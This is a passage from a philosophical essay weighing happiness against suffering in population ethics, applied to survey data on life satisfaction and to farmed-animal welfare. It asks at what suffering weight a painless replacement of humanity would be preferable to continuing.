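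That leaves the outweighing premise. Mogensen suggests that some lives might be so good that they can make up for any number of barely bad ones. We could represent each life by two numbers, one for important things such as autonomy or meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains, and compare populations on the second number only if they tie on the first. A good life at (1, 0) and a million barely bad lives at (0, −1) add up to (1, −1,000,000), which is better than an empty world at (0, 0). A tortured life at (−100, 0) would still be worse than any number of barely bad lives, but 101 good lives would outweigh it.

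Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, argues against this kind of priority anywhere on the scale. The argument uses a series of lives that contain nothing but pain. The first is long and agonizing, and the last is one second of barely noticeable discomfort. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before it or very slightly less painful. If enough lives of agony are worse than any number of lives like the last one, then somewhere in the series there must be two neighboring lives such that ten billion of the slightly milder one would not be worse than one of the slightly harsher one. Baker finds this incredible and so rejects the torture premise.

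The objection is strong, but *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* (2021) argues that views without lexical priorities face a similar dilemma. Baker considers one version of this reply, that nearly everyone already accepts a sharp break between a barely bad life and a neutral one, since no number of neutral lives is worse than a single bad life. Baker answers that a break between bad and not bad makes sense in a way that a break between two almost equally bad lives doesn't.

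We could also accept Mogensen's conclusion. People sometimes defend it with Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a very happy city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar. Many readers sympathize with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks this is because using the child this way is wrong, not because the city's happiness is too small to outweigh her misery. If the child lived in a distant country and rescuing her would destroy the city, he would no longer feel that she must be rescued. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the child's life is horrific but very mild compared with the worst possible suffering, and that a defender of the view can set the threshold much lower.

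Mogensen thinks the conclusion's greatest drawback is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that this is a drawback only if extinction is bad, which one could reasonably doubt, especially if it happened because people chose to have no more children. Anyone asking whether non-sentient succession would be a loss should take this objection seriously, since it would be circular to reject a lexical threshold because it favors replacement and then cite that rejection as evidence that replacement is bad.

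### Subtracting a fixed amount from each life

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of every life and add up the results, without multiplying suffering by anything. Thornley (2022) explains in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that the aim is to avoid implying that we can improve the world by adding lives that are barely worth living. If the critical level is 2, a life at 8 adds 6, a life at 1 subtracts 1, and a life at −6 subtracts 8.

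In the 100-life example, the average life is worth 660/100 = 6.6 units. The future therefore scores 660 − 100c, where c is the critical level. Continuing is better than painless replacement if c is below 6.6. The future scores 160 at a critical level of 5 and −40 at a critical level of 7. This assumes that all 100 lives have yet to begin. People who are already alive exist in both outcomes, so subtracting c from their lives doesn't affect the comparison.

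Mogensen points out that a positive critical level works in one respect like giving bad lives extra weight, since adding one life at 8 and another at −8 makes the world worse. But the two approaches can disagree. Suppose there were 200 lives instead of 100, each half as long, with half the happiness and half the suffering. Total happiness and suffering would be the same, so the thresholds of 3.44 and 12 wouldn't change. But we would subtract the critical level c 200 times instead of 100, so continuing would be better only if c were below 3.3.

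Combining the approaches is much more demanding than using either alone. At a moment-level weight of 3, the future scores 120, enough to beat painless replacement. But that is only 1.2 per life, so adding a critical level of even 2 would favor replacement.

The main objection to a positive critical level is that it sometimes favors adding awful lives over adding good ones. If the critical level is 5, a life at −100 counts as −105, while a life at 4 counts as −1. Adding one person in agony would then be better than adding 106 people whose lives are worth living. A lexical threshold would at least avoid this result.

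Thornley also discusses views with a range of critical levels, on which one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. If the range is 0 to 5, continuing scores between 160 and 660 in the example, so it is better than painless replacement. If the range is 0 to 10, continuing scores between −340 and 660, so it is neither better nor worse. Thornley prefers to say that the exchange rates between goods and bads are imprecise. For example, if there were no fact about where w lay between 2 and 5, the 100-life future would score anywhere from 390 to −420 under moment-level weighting, and neither outcome would be better.

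### When happy lives add nothing

According to the procreation asymmetry, adding a life that is not worth living makes the world worse, but adding a life that is worth living makes it neither better nor worse. This asymmetry seems to favor replacement much more readily than any suffering weight does. If the 100 people have yet to be born, the ninety good lives add nothing and the ten bad ones subtract 60. Replacement then looks better even at a weight of 1, and would still look better if there were 90 million good lives. Nils Holtug argued similarly that the asymmetry favors letting humanity die out, because a few of the billions of future people would surely be miserable.

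Mogensen replies that this argument depends on assuming that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. People who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny this.

"Neutral" must mean that a world with an extra good life is neither better nor worse than the original, nor equally good. If it meant equally good, adding a person at 5 and adding the same person at 6 would both be exactly as good as adding nobody, and so exactly as good as each other, but the person would clearly be better off at 6.

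Mogensen then compares three outcomes for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, adapting an argument by John Broome:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B isn't worse than A, because it only adds a good life. C is better than B, because the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So C can't be worse than A, or B would be too. Yet C differs from A only in that Afryea loses something, which is bad, and Beom-seok gains a good life, which is neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because the neutral addition keeps the loss from making C worse than A.

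A similar argument applies to the 100 lives. Suppose all 100 people would have lives at 1. Adding them would be neutral, and so no worse than adding nobody. Now suppose ninety of them would instead have lives at 8 and the other ten lives at −6. The gains total 630 and the losses 70, so this seems to be an improvement. If it is, the 100-life future can't be worse than an empty one, even though ten people in it have bad lives and, under the asymmetry, the ninety good lives don't count in its favor.

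The last step, however, still depends on the suffering weight. At a life-level weight above 10.33, raising the ninety and lowering the ten is no longer an improvement, because the resulting score is below the original 100. Starting with lives even closer to zero allows a higher weight, but no such starting point works once the weight passes 12. The reply therefore defends the human future only against people who use a weight below the threshold we had already found.

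Mogensen makes the same point against David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar's reason is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, whereas the absence of pleasure is not bad if nobody exists to miss it. He accepts that a mildly pleasant life with no suffering would be no worse than never existing. But a life with 5 units of happiness in one period and 1 unit of suffering in the next seems better for the person than a life with 1 unit of happiness in each. So the first life can't be worse than never existing either, unless nobody can ever gain by accepting some pain for greater happiness.

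None of this shows that replacement would be a loss. Greedy neutrality can offset good things as well as bad ones. Suppose that replacement leaves Afryea at 5 and prevents Beom-seok's birth, while continuing leaves Afryea at 6, by sparing her some transition suffering, and gives Beom-seok a life at 1. A third outcome with both of them at 5 would be better than continuing, since it is equal and has a higher total, but it would not be better than replacement, since it only adds a good life. So continuing can't be better than replacement, even though it seems obviously better because it benefits Afryea and gives Beom-seok a life worth living.

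## Estimates of how good human lives are

The happiness-to-suffering ratio (H/S) of 3.44 is for a hypothetical population of 100 people. Nobody has measured the ratio for real people, which would require adding up everything they feel. Instead, researchers have asked people to rate their lives as a whole, to say what they felt yesterday, to report on random moments of the day, and to say which of those moments they would rather have missed. Calculating H/S from any of these answers requires an assumption, usually about where zero lies on the scale or how intense the feelings are, and the result often depends more on that assumption than on the data.

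### The ladder

The largest body of data comes from the Gallup World Poll. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible life, and to say which step they are on now. More than 100,000 people in over 140 countries typically answer each year, according to Our World in Data.

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer over three years. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest rankings, which cover 2023 to 2025. The news site Particle.news, in *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), lists Finland at the top with 7.764 and Afghanistan at the bottom with 1.446. Contestabile puts the world average at 5.4. It was 5.3 in the earliest polls and had fallen to 5.1 by 2019, so it has changed little in two decades. Young people's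 ratings have changed more. Gallup finds that young people in most parts of the world rate their lives more highly than young people used to, but in several rich countries they rate them lower.

An average of 5.4 is slightly above the midpoint of the ladder, but the midpoint isn't necessarily neutral. The question defines only the top and bottom steps, and respondents interpret the rest for themselves. To derive a happiness-to-suffering ratio from their answers, we need to decide which step counts as neutral.

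### Contestabile's calculation

Contestabile puts the zero at 5. His data are the answers from 2005 to mid-2011, weighted by each country's population aged 15 and over:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people (%) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 26.2 | 14.7 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Contestabile counts each step above 5 as a unit of happiness and each step below 5 as a unit of suffering. For every 100 people, this gives 97.3 units of happiness and 64.1 of suffering. With equal weights, the total is +33.2. If suffering counts double, the total is 97.3 − 128.2 = −30.9. He considers double a fair rough average of the weights that Caviola and colleagues found.

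In a more detailed version, the weight rises from 1.5 on step 4 to 3 on step 0, because the survey weights were higher for extreme feelings. Suffering then makes up 58.6% of the weighted total and happiness 41.4%. Contestabile concludes that suffering outweighs happiness in the world as most people would weigh them, though he calls the result provisional.

On these figures, the threshold weight for painless replacement is 97.3/64.1, or about 1.52. A weight of 2 is well above that, and even the lowest weights in the surveys, 1.5 and 1.6 from the study of equally intense mild feelings, are very close to it. So if 5 is the right zero point, the extra weight an ordinary person puts on suffering is about enough to make human lives today worse than nothing overall.

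### How much depends on the zero

To try other zeros, let m be the average score and n the neutral point on the ladder. Some people are above n and others below it. Let U be the average surplus above n and D the average shortfall below it, both averaged over everyone, so that a person at 7 counts as having a shortfall of zero. The average score is then above the neutral point by

m − n = U − D.

The threshold weight for painless replacement is H/S, which here is U/D. Substituting U = (m − n) + D gives

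threshold = 1 + (m − n)/D.

In Contestabile's data m is 5.332. The table gives the threshold for four neutral points.

| Neutral point (n) | People below it | Average surplus (U) | Average shortfall (D) | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 3.391 | 0.059 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 2.480 | 0.148 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 18.4% | 1.664 | 0.332 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 30.9% | 0.973 | 0.641 | 1.5 |

Every row uses the same answers. Lowering the neutral point by three steps makes the threshold nearly forty times as high, mostly because D falls sharply. Few people place themselves on the bottom steps, and as the neutral point drops, those who do end up only a step or two below it.

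We can also calculate how high the zero would have to be for a given weight to favor painless replacement. With a weight of 2, it would have to be above 4.76. With a weight of 3.1, the average answer in the torture study, it would have to be above about 4.4. Even with a weight of 100, the typical answer when participants had to press a button to create the world, it would have to be above 1.5.

Smaller choices, such as the wording of the survey question, also matter when the zero is near the average. Contestabile notes that people give answers about half a point higher when asked how satisfied they are with their life as a whole than when asked the ladder question. Contestabile thinks the word "satisfied" pushes answers up, while critics of the ladder think its imagery brings wealth and status to mind. If everyone moved up half a point and the zero stayed at 5, the threshold would nearly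 double, from 1.5 to 2.7.

Two people who both answer 6 may also not be equally well off. Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues point out that most research on self-reported wellbeing implicitly assumes that everybody uses the scale in the same way. Random differences in how people use it largely cancel out in the average, m, but not in the average shortfall below the neutral point, D. If everyone's life were really at 5, and half of people said 4 while the other half said 6, the average would still be 5. But with a neutral point of 5, we would record an average shortfall of half a point, even though nobody was below neutral. This noise exaggerates the suffering and makes the threshold too low whenever the average is above the neutral point.

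### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher William MacAskill defends a more optimistic view of the world in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Contestabile, MacAskill objects that suffering doesn't necessarily dominate a life scored below the midpoint, and that life may become worth living at a score as low as 1 or 2. If he is right, the table's top row is close to the truth, and hardly anyone would weight suffering heavily enough to favor replacement.

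Contestabile replies that people who give low scores typically do report dissatisfaction, stress and bad feelings, so it would be strange to call steps 2 to 4 happiness. He adds that if the mildest of these states are too mild to be called suffering, then the mildest states above 5 shouldn't be called happiness either. Leaving out both would still leave more weighted suffering than happiness, because the weighted suffering is larger at every distance from the midpoint. One step away, for example, the weighted suffering is 12.5 × 1.5 = 18.75 and the happiness is 14.7.

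This is a fair answer to someone who accepts 5 as the neutral point and wants to ignore scores just below it, but MacAskill disputes the neutral point itself. If life is neutral at 3, a person on step 4 is mildly happy, and there is nothing to leave out in exchange. The evidence about stress doesn't settle where the neutral point is either, since a person can have a lot of stress and still have more happiness than suffering.

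The second reply is better. Contestabile distinguishes the level at which happiness and suffering balance from the level at which someone would rather exist than not. People may prefer to go on living even when their suffering is greater than their happiness, and if so, the second level is lower than the first. Finding that people want to live at step 2 wouldn't show that they are happy there, because they might only find their suffering tolerable.

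MacAskill's own survey evidence supports the distinction. When asked directly, 16% of Americans said their lives contained more suffering than happiness, 44% said about the same amount of each, and 40% said more happiness. But only 9% said they wished they had never been born. So at least 7% thought their lives contained more suffering than happiness but didn't wish they had never been born. Results from India were similar.

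These percentages line up surprisingly well with the ladder. In the world distribution, 18.4% of people are on steps 0 to 3, 38.7% on steps 4 and 5, and 42.9% on step 6 or higher, which is close to 16%, 44% and 40%. The 9% who wished they had never been born match the 8.9% on steps 0 to 2. This would put the point where happiness and suffering balance at around 4.5, and the level at which people are glad to exist nearer to 3. The comparison is loose, because the surveys asked different people and Americans stand higher on the ladder than most of the world. Still, a zero of 4.5 gives a threshold of 2.7, and a cruder calculation, which assumes the happy 40% are as far above zero as the unhappy 16% are below it, gives 40/16, or 2.5.

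### Asking people where zero is

Researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much wellbeing they produce, have worked hardest on the neutral point. They need this zero point to compare charities that save lives with charities that improve them. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the example of someone whose life is saved and who then lives 30 more years at 7 out of 10. If the neutral point is 5, the person gains 2 points of wellbeing a year, or 60 in total. If it is 2, the person gains 5 points a year, or 150 in total.

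Dupret and Plant collected every estimate they could find. The last column below applies each estimate to the ladder distribution, which is questionable for the surveys that used other scales.

| What people had to judge | Participants | Neutral point | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | About 500 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 | 147 |
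| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 | 57.5 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 | 32 |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 | 29 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 | 27 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 | 1.04 |
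| The minimum acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 | 0.42 |

The average of the eight is 2.82, which would give a threshold of 20, but I doubt anybody should use it. The answers form two groups, with nothing between 2.54 and 5.30, and the average falls in that gap because six questions happened to be about death or non-existence and two were not. The bottom row is below 1, so even a classical utilitarian would have to favor painless replacement.

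The second and seventh rows come from the same pilot survey by the institute and use the same life satisfaction scale. Participants put the point where life stops being worth living four points below the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance. Contestabile cites the balance point, 5.30, as a sign that the true midpoint is slightly above 5 and that his own estimate is therefore too favorable to humanity. But someone can enjoy most days and still be dissatisfied with a stalled career, so 5.30 may be the neutral point for satisfaction and be weak evidence of where good and bad feelings balance.

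Dupret and Plant suggest a reconciliation in which 2 out of 10 for life satisfaction may be roughly the point at which people expect to be neither happy nor unhappy. They argue that if wellbeing consists in happiness, the neutral point on a happiness scale should be 5, where a person is neither happy nor unhappy, but the corresponding point on a satisfaction scale might be quite different. If wellbeing instead consists in how people judge their own lives, perhaps individuals can decide for themselves where their neutral point is.

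They are uneasy about setting the zero point at any round number. Setting it at 5 implies that saving the lives of a great many people would be bad for them. Setting it at 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony, because the scale has no scores below 0. Anything in between looks arbitrary.

For a utilitarian who counts only feelings, Contestabile asks the right question, which is where happiness and suffering balance. The questions about death measure something else, since people who feel terrible can still fear dying, hope that things will improve, and want to stay for their children's sake. But if we measure happiness and suffering by the trades people are willing to make, the questions about death become somewhat more relevant. Someone who would choose a life at step 3 over no life at all seems to be judging that its good parts make up for its bad ones.

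The individual answers are also much messier than the averages. According to MacAskill's notes on the British study behind the third row, about half of the participants gave answers implying that no life on the ladder is worse than neutral, while a sizable minority implied that life on step 0 is infinitely bad. If that minority is right, the lives of the 1.7% of people on that step outweigh everyone else's happiness combined, as with Ord's lexical threshold. Follow-up interviews found that some participants had misunderstood the question.

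### Too short at the bottom

A low neutral point limits how negative a bad life can be. If the neutral point is at step 2, the best life on the ladder is 8 points above it and the worst is only 2 points below it. One person on step 4 then offsets one person living the worst life they can imagine. People who take suffering seriously would reject this, and most others would hesitate to accept it.

The high thresholds in the first table depend on how far below neutral step 0 is assumed to be. Suppose the neutral point stays at 2, but the 1.7% of people on step 0 are really much further down. For someone with a weight of 3, the total turns negative once those people are 65 points below neutral, which is about eight times as far from neutral as the top of the ladder. The ladder was not designed to measure whether the worst human lives are eight times as bad as the best are good, and some people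 would say without hesitation that they are.

The ladder also records one number for each person, so it hides the suffering of people whose lives are good on balance. The thresholds calculated from it are for life-level weighting, and strictly speaking not even for that, because people rate their lives at present and someone on step 3 this year may have been on step 8 for decades. (Averaging out the bad years would leave fewer bad lives and raise the threshold.)

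Moment-level weighting requires an estimate of the suffering that net scores on the ladder don't show. Suppose everyone's life contains, on top of the net amount, one unit of suffering and one unit of happiness. These cancel out, so no one's score changes.

| Neutral point | Threshold from the ladder alone | Threshold with one hidden unit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 3.0 |
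| 4 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

This amount is invented, but the true amount is certainly above zero, since people on step 8 also feel pain. With these figures, the huge differences between neutral points mostly disappear. Someone who weighs moments and has a weight of 3.1 would favor painless replacement if the neutral point is 3, and would fall just short of favoring it if the neutral point is 2. A low neutral point is therefore a strong argument against replacement for people who weigh whole lives, but a much weaker one for people who weigh moments.

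### Counting good and bad time

We have to ask people about their feelings, rather than their lives as a whole, to find the hidden suffering. In one large international data set that MacAskill discusses, 74% of people reported more positive than negative feelings the previous day, and 18% reported more negative ones. If the good days were as far above zero as the bad days were below it, the threshold would be 74/18, or 4.1.

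MacAskill doesn't trust these figures, although they support his case. The survey asked two yes-or-no questions about good feelings (enjoyment, and smiling or laughing) and four about bad ones (worry, sadness, depression and anger). The researchers compared the average number of yeses. MacAskill points out that it takes much less to report smiling once in a day than to report being depressed for much of it. If the bad days were twice as intense as the good ones, the threshold would be 2.1.

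Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, proposed measuring the share of the day that a person spends in an unpleasant state. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or having lunch, and rate several feelings during each one. An episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest feeling in it was negative.

This measure doesn't require comparing one person's rating of 4 with another's, because it depends only on which of a person's own feelings was strongest. But it counts all unpleasant hours the same, whether they were spent in a slow queue or passing a kidney stone. If u is the unpleasant share of the day and every hour is equally intense, the threshold is (1 − u)/u. Someone who spends a fifth of the day in unpleasant states would then have a threshold of 4. For the same share of time, the threshold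 would be 2 if the unpleasant hours were twice as intense as the others, and 0.8 if they were five times as intense.

Unpleasant episodes can include some happiness, and pleasant ones some suffering, so the count misses the weaker feelings. This matters particularly for the weak view. If suffering has a weight of 3, an hour with four units of enjoyment and two of back pain scores −2, but it is counted as pleasant.

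### Which hours people would skip

The psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene studied people's own judgments of whether their experiences are worth having. Their study of 8,500 people is unpublished, but MacAskill describes it at length in passages quoted in the blog post *On developing a taste for problems*. At random times, participants noted what they were doing and how long it would last, then said whether they would skip to the end of it if doing so had no bad consequences. The activity would still get done, so a person who skipped making tea would next find themselves drinking it.

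Participants would have skipped 40% of their lives if they could. Their bad experiences canceled out nearly 60% of the good ones, and for more than a tenth of participants, the bad outweighed the good.

If we only count time, H/S is 60/40, or 1.5. The second figure, which puts suffering at 60% of happiness, is closer to what we want and gives an H/S of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The two figures are consistent if the time people would skip was, on average, about nine tenths as intense as the time they would keep. I find that surprisingly mild. The low intensity may be because hardly anybody answers a survey during the worst hours of their life.

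The threshold of 1.7 is the most useful number in this literature because it concerns moments and its units are set by people's own choices. It is half the ratio in the 100-life example, which was therefore generous. The matching survey weights, 1.5 and 1.6, are below 1.7, so continuing is still slightly better than painless replacement. A weight of 2 would reverse the result.

MacAskill offers two reasons for thinking that impatience doesn't explain the result. The worry is that people might skip even an enjoyable car journey to a theme park, just to get to the rides sooner. He notes that this would be irrational, because they would get the rides anyway and lose a pleasant drive, but people are often irrational about waiting. The first reason is that people in a smaller study skipped about as much when they looked back over the previous day and had nothing left to be impatient for. The second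 is that happier people skip less. If impatience were the only cause, happy and unhappy people should skip equally often.

Neither reason deals with neutral time. Nobody loses anything by skipping an hour that feels like nothing, so some of the 40% may be time in which people were bored but not suffering, or waiting and not feeling much. If a quarter of the skipped time was neutral, only 30% of life was bad, and on a simple count of time the ratio of good to bad rises from 1.5 to 60/30, or 2.

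Skipping also measures what people want, for whatever reason they want it. A parent might refuse to skip a miserable night with a sick child because it feels wrong not to be there. Someone who wanted to count only feelings would count that night as bad, even though the parent chose not to skip it.

### Benatar's case against self-reports

All this evidence depends on people's reports about themselves, but in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) David Benatar argues that actual lives are much worse than the people living them think. Mogensen quotes his conclusion that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". Benatar's case also rests partly on the argument that the absence of pleasure is no loss if there is nobody to miss it.

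Benatar gives three psychological reasons why people overrate their lives. They remember good things more readily than bad ones and are too optimistic about the future. They adapt to misfortune and eventually rate their lives about as highly as before. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook hardships that everybody shares. Benatar's examples include hunger, tiredness, itches, a full bladder, and being too hot or too cold, which take up much of every day but which people rarely mention.

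If he is right about the direction of the error, its size matters a great deal. If everyone places themselves one step too high, the effect is the same as raising the neutral point by one, so each threshold in the first table drops to the one in the row below. The threshold falls from 5.0 to 1.5 with a neutral point of 4, and from 1.5 to 0.4 with a neutral point of 5. For someone with a weight of 3.1, an error of 0.4 steps is enough to lower the threshold to their weight if the neutral point is 4, compared with 1.4 steps if it is 3 and 2.4 steps if it is 2.

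Adaptation is the weakest of the three reasons if feelings are what count. MacAskill's notes give the example of someone who permanently injures a leg, is unhappy at first, and later returns to their earlier level of happiness. That person suffers less than they did just after the injury, so a higher score is accurate. It would be a mistake only if the person still felt as bad but had changed what they meant by a 7. Both probably happen, and we can't tell from a ladder score which has occurred.

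Rosy memory is easier to test, because sampling people at random moments leaves little room for memory errors. In the skipping studies, people looking back over a day chose to skip about as much as people answering on the spot, so a day isn't long enough for the bad parts to fade. But ladder answers rely on memories of a whole decade, which could still be much too positive. People who would skip 40% of their lives also sound less contented than people who say they are doing fine, and Benatar could reasonably cite this as support.

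Benatar's point about comparison with others is harder to dismiss, because it concerns hardships that everyone shares. Comparison can't raise everybody's score through differences between people, since someone who compares well with the neighbors has neighbors who compare badly. But shared hardships would drop out of everyone's answers. If so, the ladder measures how people are doing relative to a normal life, not whether a normal life is good. This is another reason not to rely heavily on 5 as the ladder's zero point. The problem affects the skipping studies less, because a person who is cold and tired can just say that they would rather skip this hour.

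It also matters who corrects the reports. A commenter on the forum post *What is a neutral life like* points out that well-intentioned eugenicists killed many people who considered their own lives worthwhile. The commenter would rather trust what people want for themselves than an observer's opinion of whether such a life would be worth creating, even if that leads to a good deal of error. This history is a reason for great caution about acting on Benatar's view, but it isn't evidence that the self-reports are accurate. The same commenter thinks they are too positive for a different reason, which is that researchers rarely talk to people in the last months of life or people too ill to answer.

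### People the surveys miss

Contestabile lists four groups that the Gallup poll reaches poorly or not at all. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, around 300 million are homeless, 1.3 billion have a disability, many of whom face serious barriers to taking part, and about 120 million have fled conflict or violence. These figures add up to roughly 31% of the world's population, although many people belong to several groups. Contestabile leaves these groups out of his calculation because nobody knows how many people the poll misses or how they would answer. Many disabled people would presumably answer much like everyone else.

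Suppose the poll misses one person in twenty, and all of them are on step 1. Including them lowers the average only from 5.3 to 5.1, but the shortfall grows quickly.

| Neutral point | Threshold | Threshold with the missing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Accounting for the missing people roughly halves the threshold if the zero point is low, but with a zero point of 2 or 3 the threshold stays well above the average survey weights. With a zero point of 4, it falls to 3.4, not far above 3.1. The poll also leaves out everyone under 15. Nobody has comparable worldwide data for children, and including them could shift the result in either direction.

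Participants in the skipping studies were somewhat richer and better educated than average, and MacAskill notes that the results don't represent prisoners, who are 0.7% of the US population, or homeless people, who are 0.17%. These groups are small, but the threshold of 1.7 is only slightly above the weight of 1.6. If prisoners and homeless people had no happiness and ten times the average suffering, the threshold would drop to about 1.5. The last months of life might matter about as much. Six months is 0.7% of a seventy-year life, and if most people's last six months were that bad, those months alone could bring the threshold below 1.6.

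## Animals and the long-run future in the balance

Prisoners and homeless people can shift the threshold weight only slightly, because there are so few of them, but farmed chickens outnumber people by about three to one. A utilitarian counts every being that can feel, now or later, so H and S must include the happiness and suffering of chickens, wild fish and people born ten thousand years from now. The total could therefore be below zero even if every human life were net-positive after suffering gets its extra weight.

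Animals matter to the comparison only if their welfare differs between the two outcomes. If a blackbird's life goes the same way whether or not AI systems replace humanity, its happiness and suffering cancel out. Farmed chickens are different, because AI systems don't eat and would presumably have no use for chicken farms.

### Farmed animals

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Fish are harder to count because the official figures give only their weight. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* cites two estimates of how many farmed fish people kill each year, 77 billion (with a range of 29 to 149 billion) and 124 billion.

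To sum welfare, we need the number of animals alive at any one time, since most broilers (chickens bred for meat) live for less than two months. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that farms hold 24 billion living chickens, including 10 billion broilers and 7 to 10 billion laying hens, and 1 billion pigs.

The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare scientist Sara Shields have each scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. Norwood's scores appear in *Compassion, by the Pound*, which he wrote with Jayson Lusk. The totals below apply both sets of scores to the whole world and assume that there are 8 billion laying hens, all in cages.

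| Animal | Number alive | Norwood | Shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | 10 billion | 3 | −8 |
| Caged hens | 8 billion | −8 | −7 |
| Pigs | 1 billion | −2 | −5 |
| Total, in billions of points | | −36 | −141 |

Both totals are negative, but Shields's is about four times as large. Norwood and Shields nearly agree about caged hens. The gap comes from broilers, which Norwood thinks have mildly good lives and Shields thinks have terrible ones. Norwood gave cage-free hens a score of 2, so his total would rise to zero if about 45% of hens were cage-free.

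When Knutsson (2013) asked Norwood how he had arrived at his scores, Norwood described the scores as "little more than judgment calls". He had concentrated on what the animals feel through most of their lives, so long-lasting misery affected the scores greatly, while slaughter and transport, which are brief, hardly affected them. The parents of broilers go hungry for most of their lives because farmers restrict their feed, and Norwood gave them −4. He gave conventional breeding sows −7. But one breeding hen produces a great many broilers, so the breeders' misery makes little difference to the total.

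Several people who have assessed the same animals think Norwood's scores are too high. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, a generally admiring review of the book, calls its welfare scores "far too optimistic". Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, think it highly likely that most intensively farmed animals suffer more than they enjoy. They describe broilers living in windowless sheds with less than a square foot each, many of them lame because breeders have selected for rapid growth. There is also some evidence that researchers have underestimated chickens' pain. For Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three animal welfare scientists repeated four published estimates of how long farmed chickens spend in pain, and the published figures were consistently conservative.

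However, even with better measurements of time in pain, we can't tell whether a chicken's life is good on balance without also deciding how intense the pain is. Suppose a hen has fifteen hours of mild contentment a day and one hour of disabling pain. If the pain is 100 times as intense as the contentment, the day scores 15 − 100 = −85. If it is only ten times as intense, the day scores 15 − 10 = +5. *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* makes the same tenfold cut to an earlier guess about the intensity of disabling pain, and acknowledges that even smaller changes to some of the guesses could turn farmed animals' lives from negative to positive.

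Economists face the same difficulty. In *Monetizing the Externalities of Animal Agriculture*, Kuruc and McFadden (2021) added animals' welfare to an economic model of climate change and farming. They found that animal farming imposes large costs on society, mostly through harm to the animals, but this result follows from their assumption that the animals' lives are worse than nonexistence. They defend this assumption but call it untestable.

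### How much a chicken counts

A hen with a score of −8 may suffer less than a person with the same score, because a hen may be unable to feel as intensely. To see how much this matters, suppose the world's 8 billion people have the same mix of lives as the 100 in the earlier example, with nine in ten at 8 and the rest at −6. The good lives then add up to 57.6 billion points and the bad ones to −4.8 billion. With life-level weighting, the threshold for painless replacement is still 57.6/4.8 = 12.

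Including farmed animals lowers the threshold if they disappear along with humanity. If each animal point counts for a tenth of a human point, Norwood's scores add 3 billion points of happiness from broilers and 6.6 billion points of suffering from hens and pigs. The threshold then falls to 60.6/11.4, or about 5.3.

| Value of an animal point | Threshold with Norwood's scores | Threshold with Shields's scores |
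|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 |
| 1/400 of a human point | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| 1/10 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| The same as a human point | 1.2 | 0.4 |

In the middle rows, the verdict depends on whose scores we use. If an animal point counts for a third of a human one, a person who gives suffering twice the weight of happiness would oppose painless replacement on Norwood's scores and favor it on Shields's. If an animal point counts for a tenth, the average weight in the torture survey, 3.1, is well below Norwood's threshold and just above Shields's. In the bottom row, even a classical utilitarian would favor replacement on Shields's scores, though people's own lives are excellent.

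The second row is roughly what we get by counting neurons. A chicken has about 200 million and a person about 86 billion, so a chicken would count for about a four-hundredth as much as a person. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022) reports that MacAskill uses neuron counts in this way in *What We Owe the Future*. With these weights, the chickens and pigs make little difference whichever scores we choose. Browning and Veit find weights based on neuron counts unconvincing and argue that animals are so numerous that only an implausibly low weight would stop them from dominating the sum.

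No neutral party can settle the moral weight of chickens. Most people who study it professionally cared about animals before they started, and people who eat chicken have a motive to keep the estimate low.

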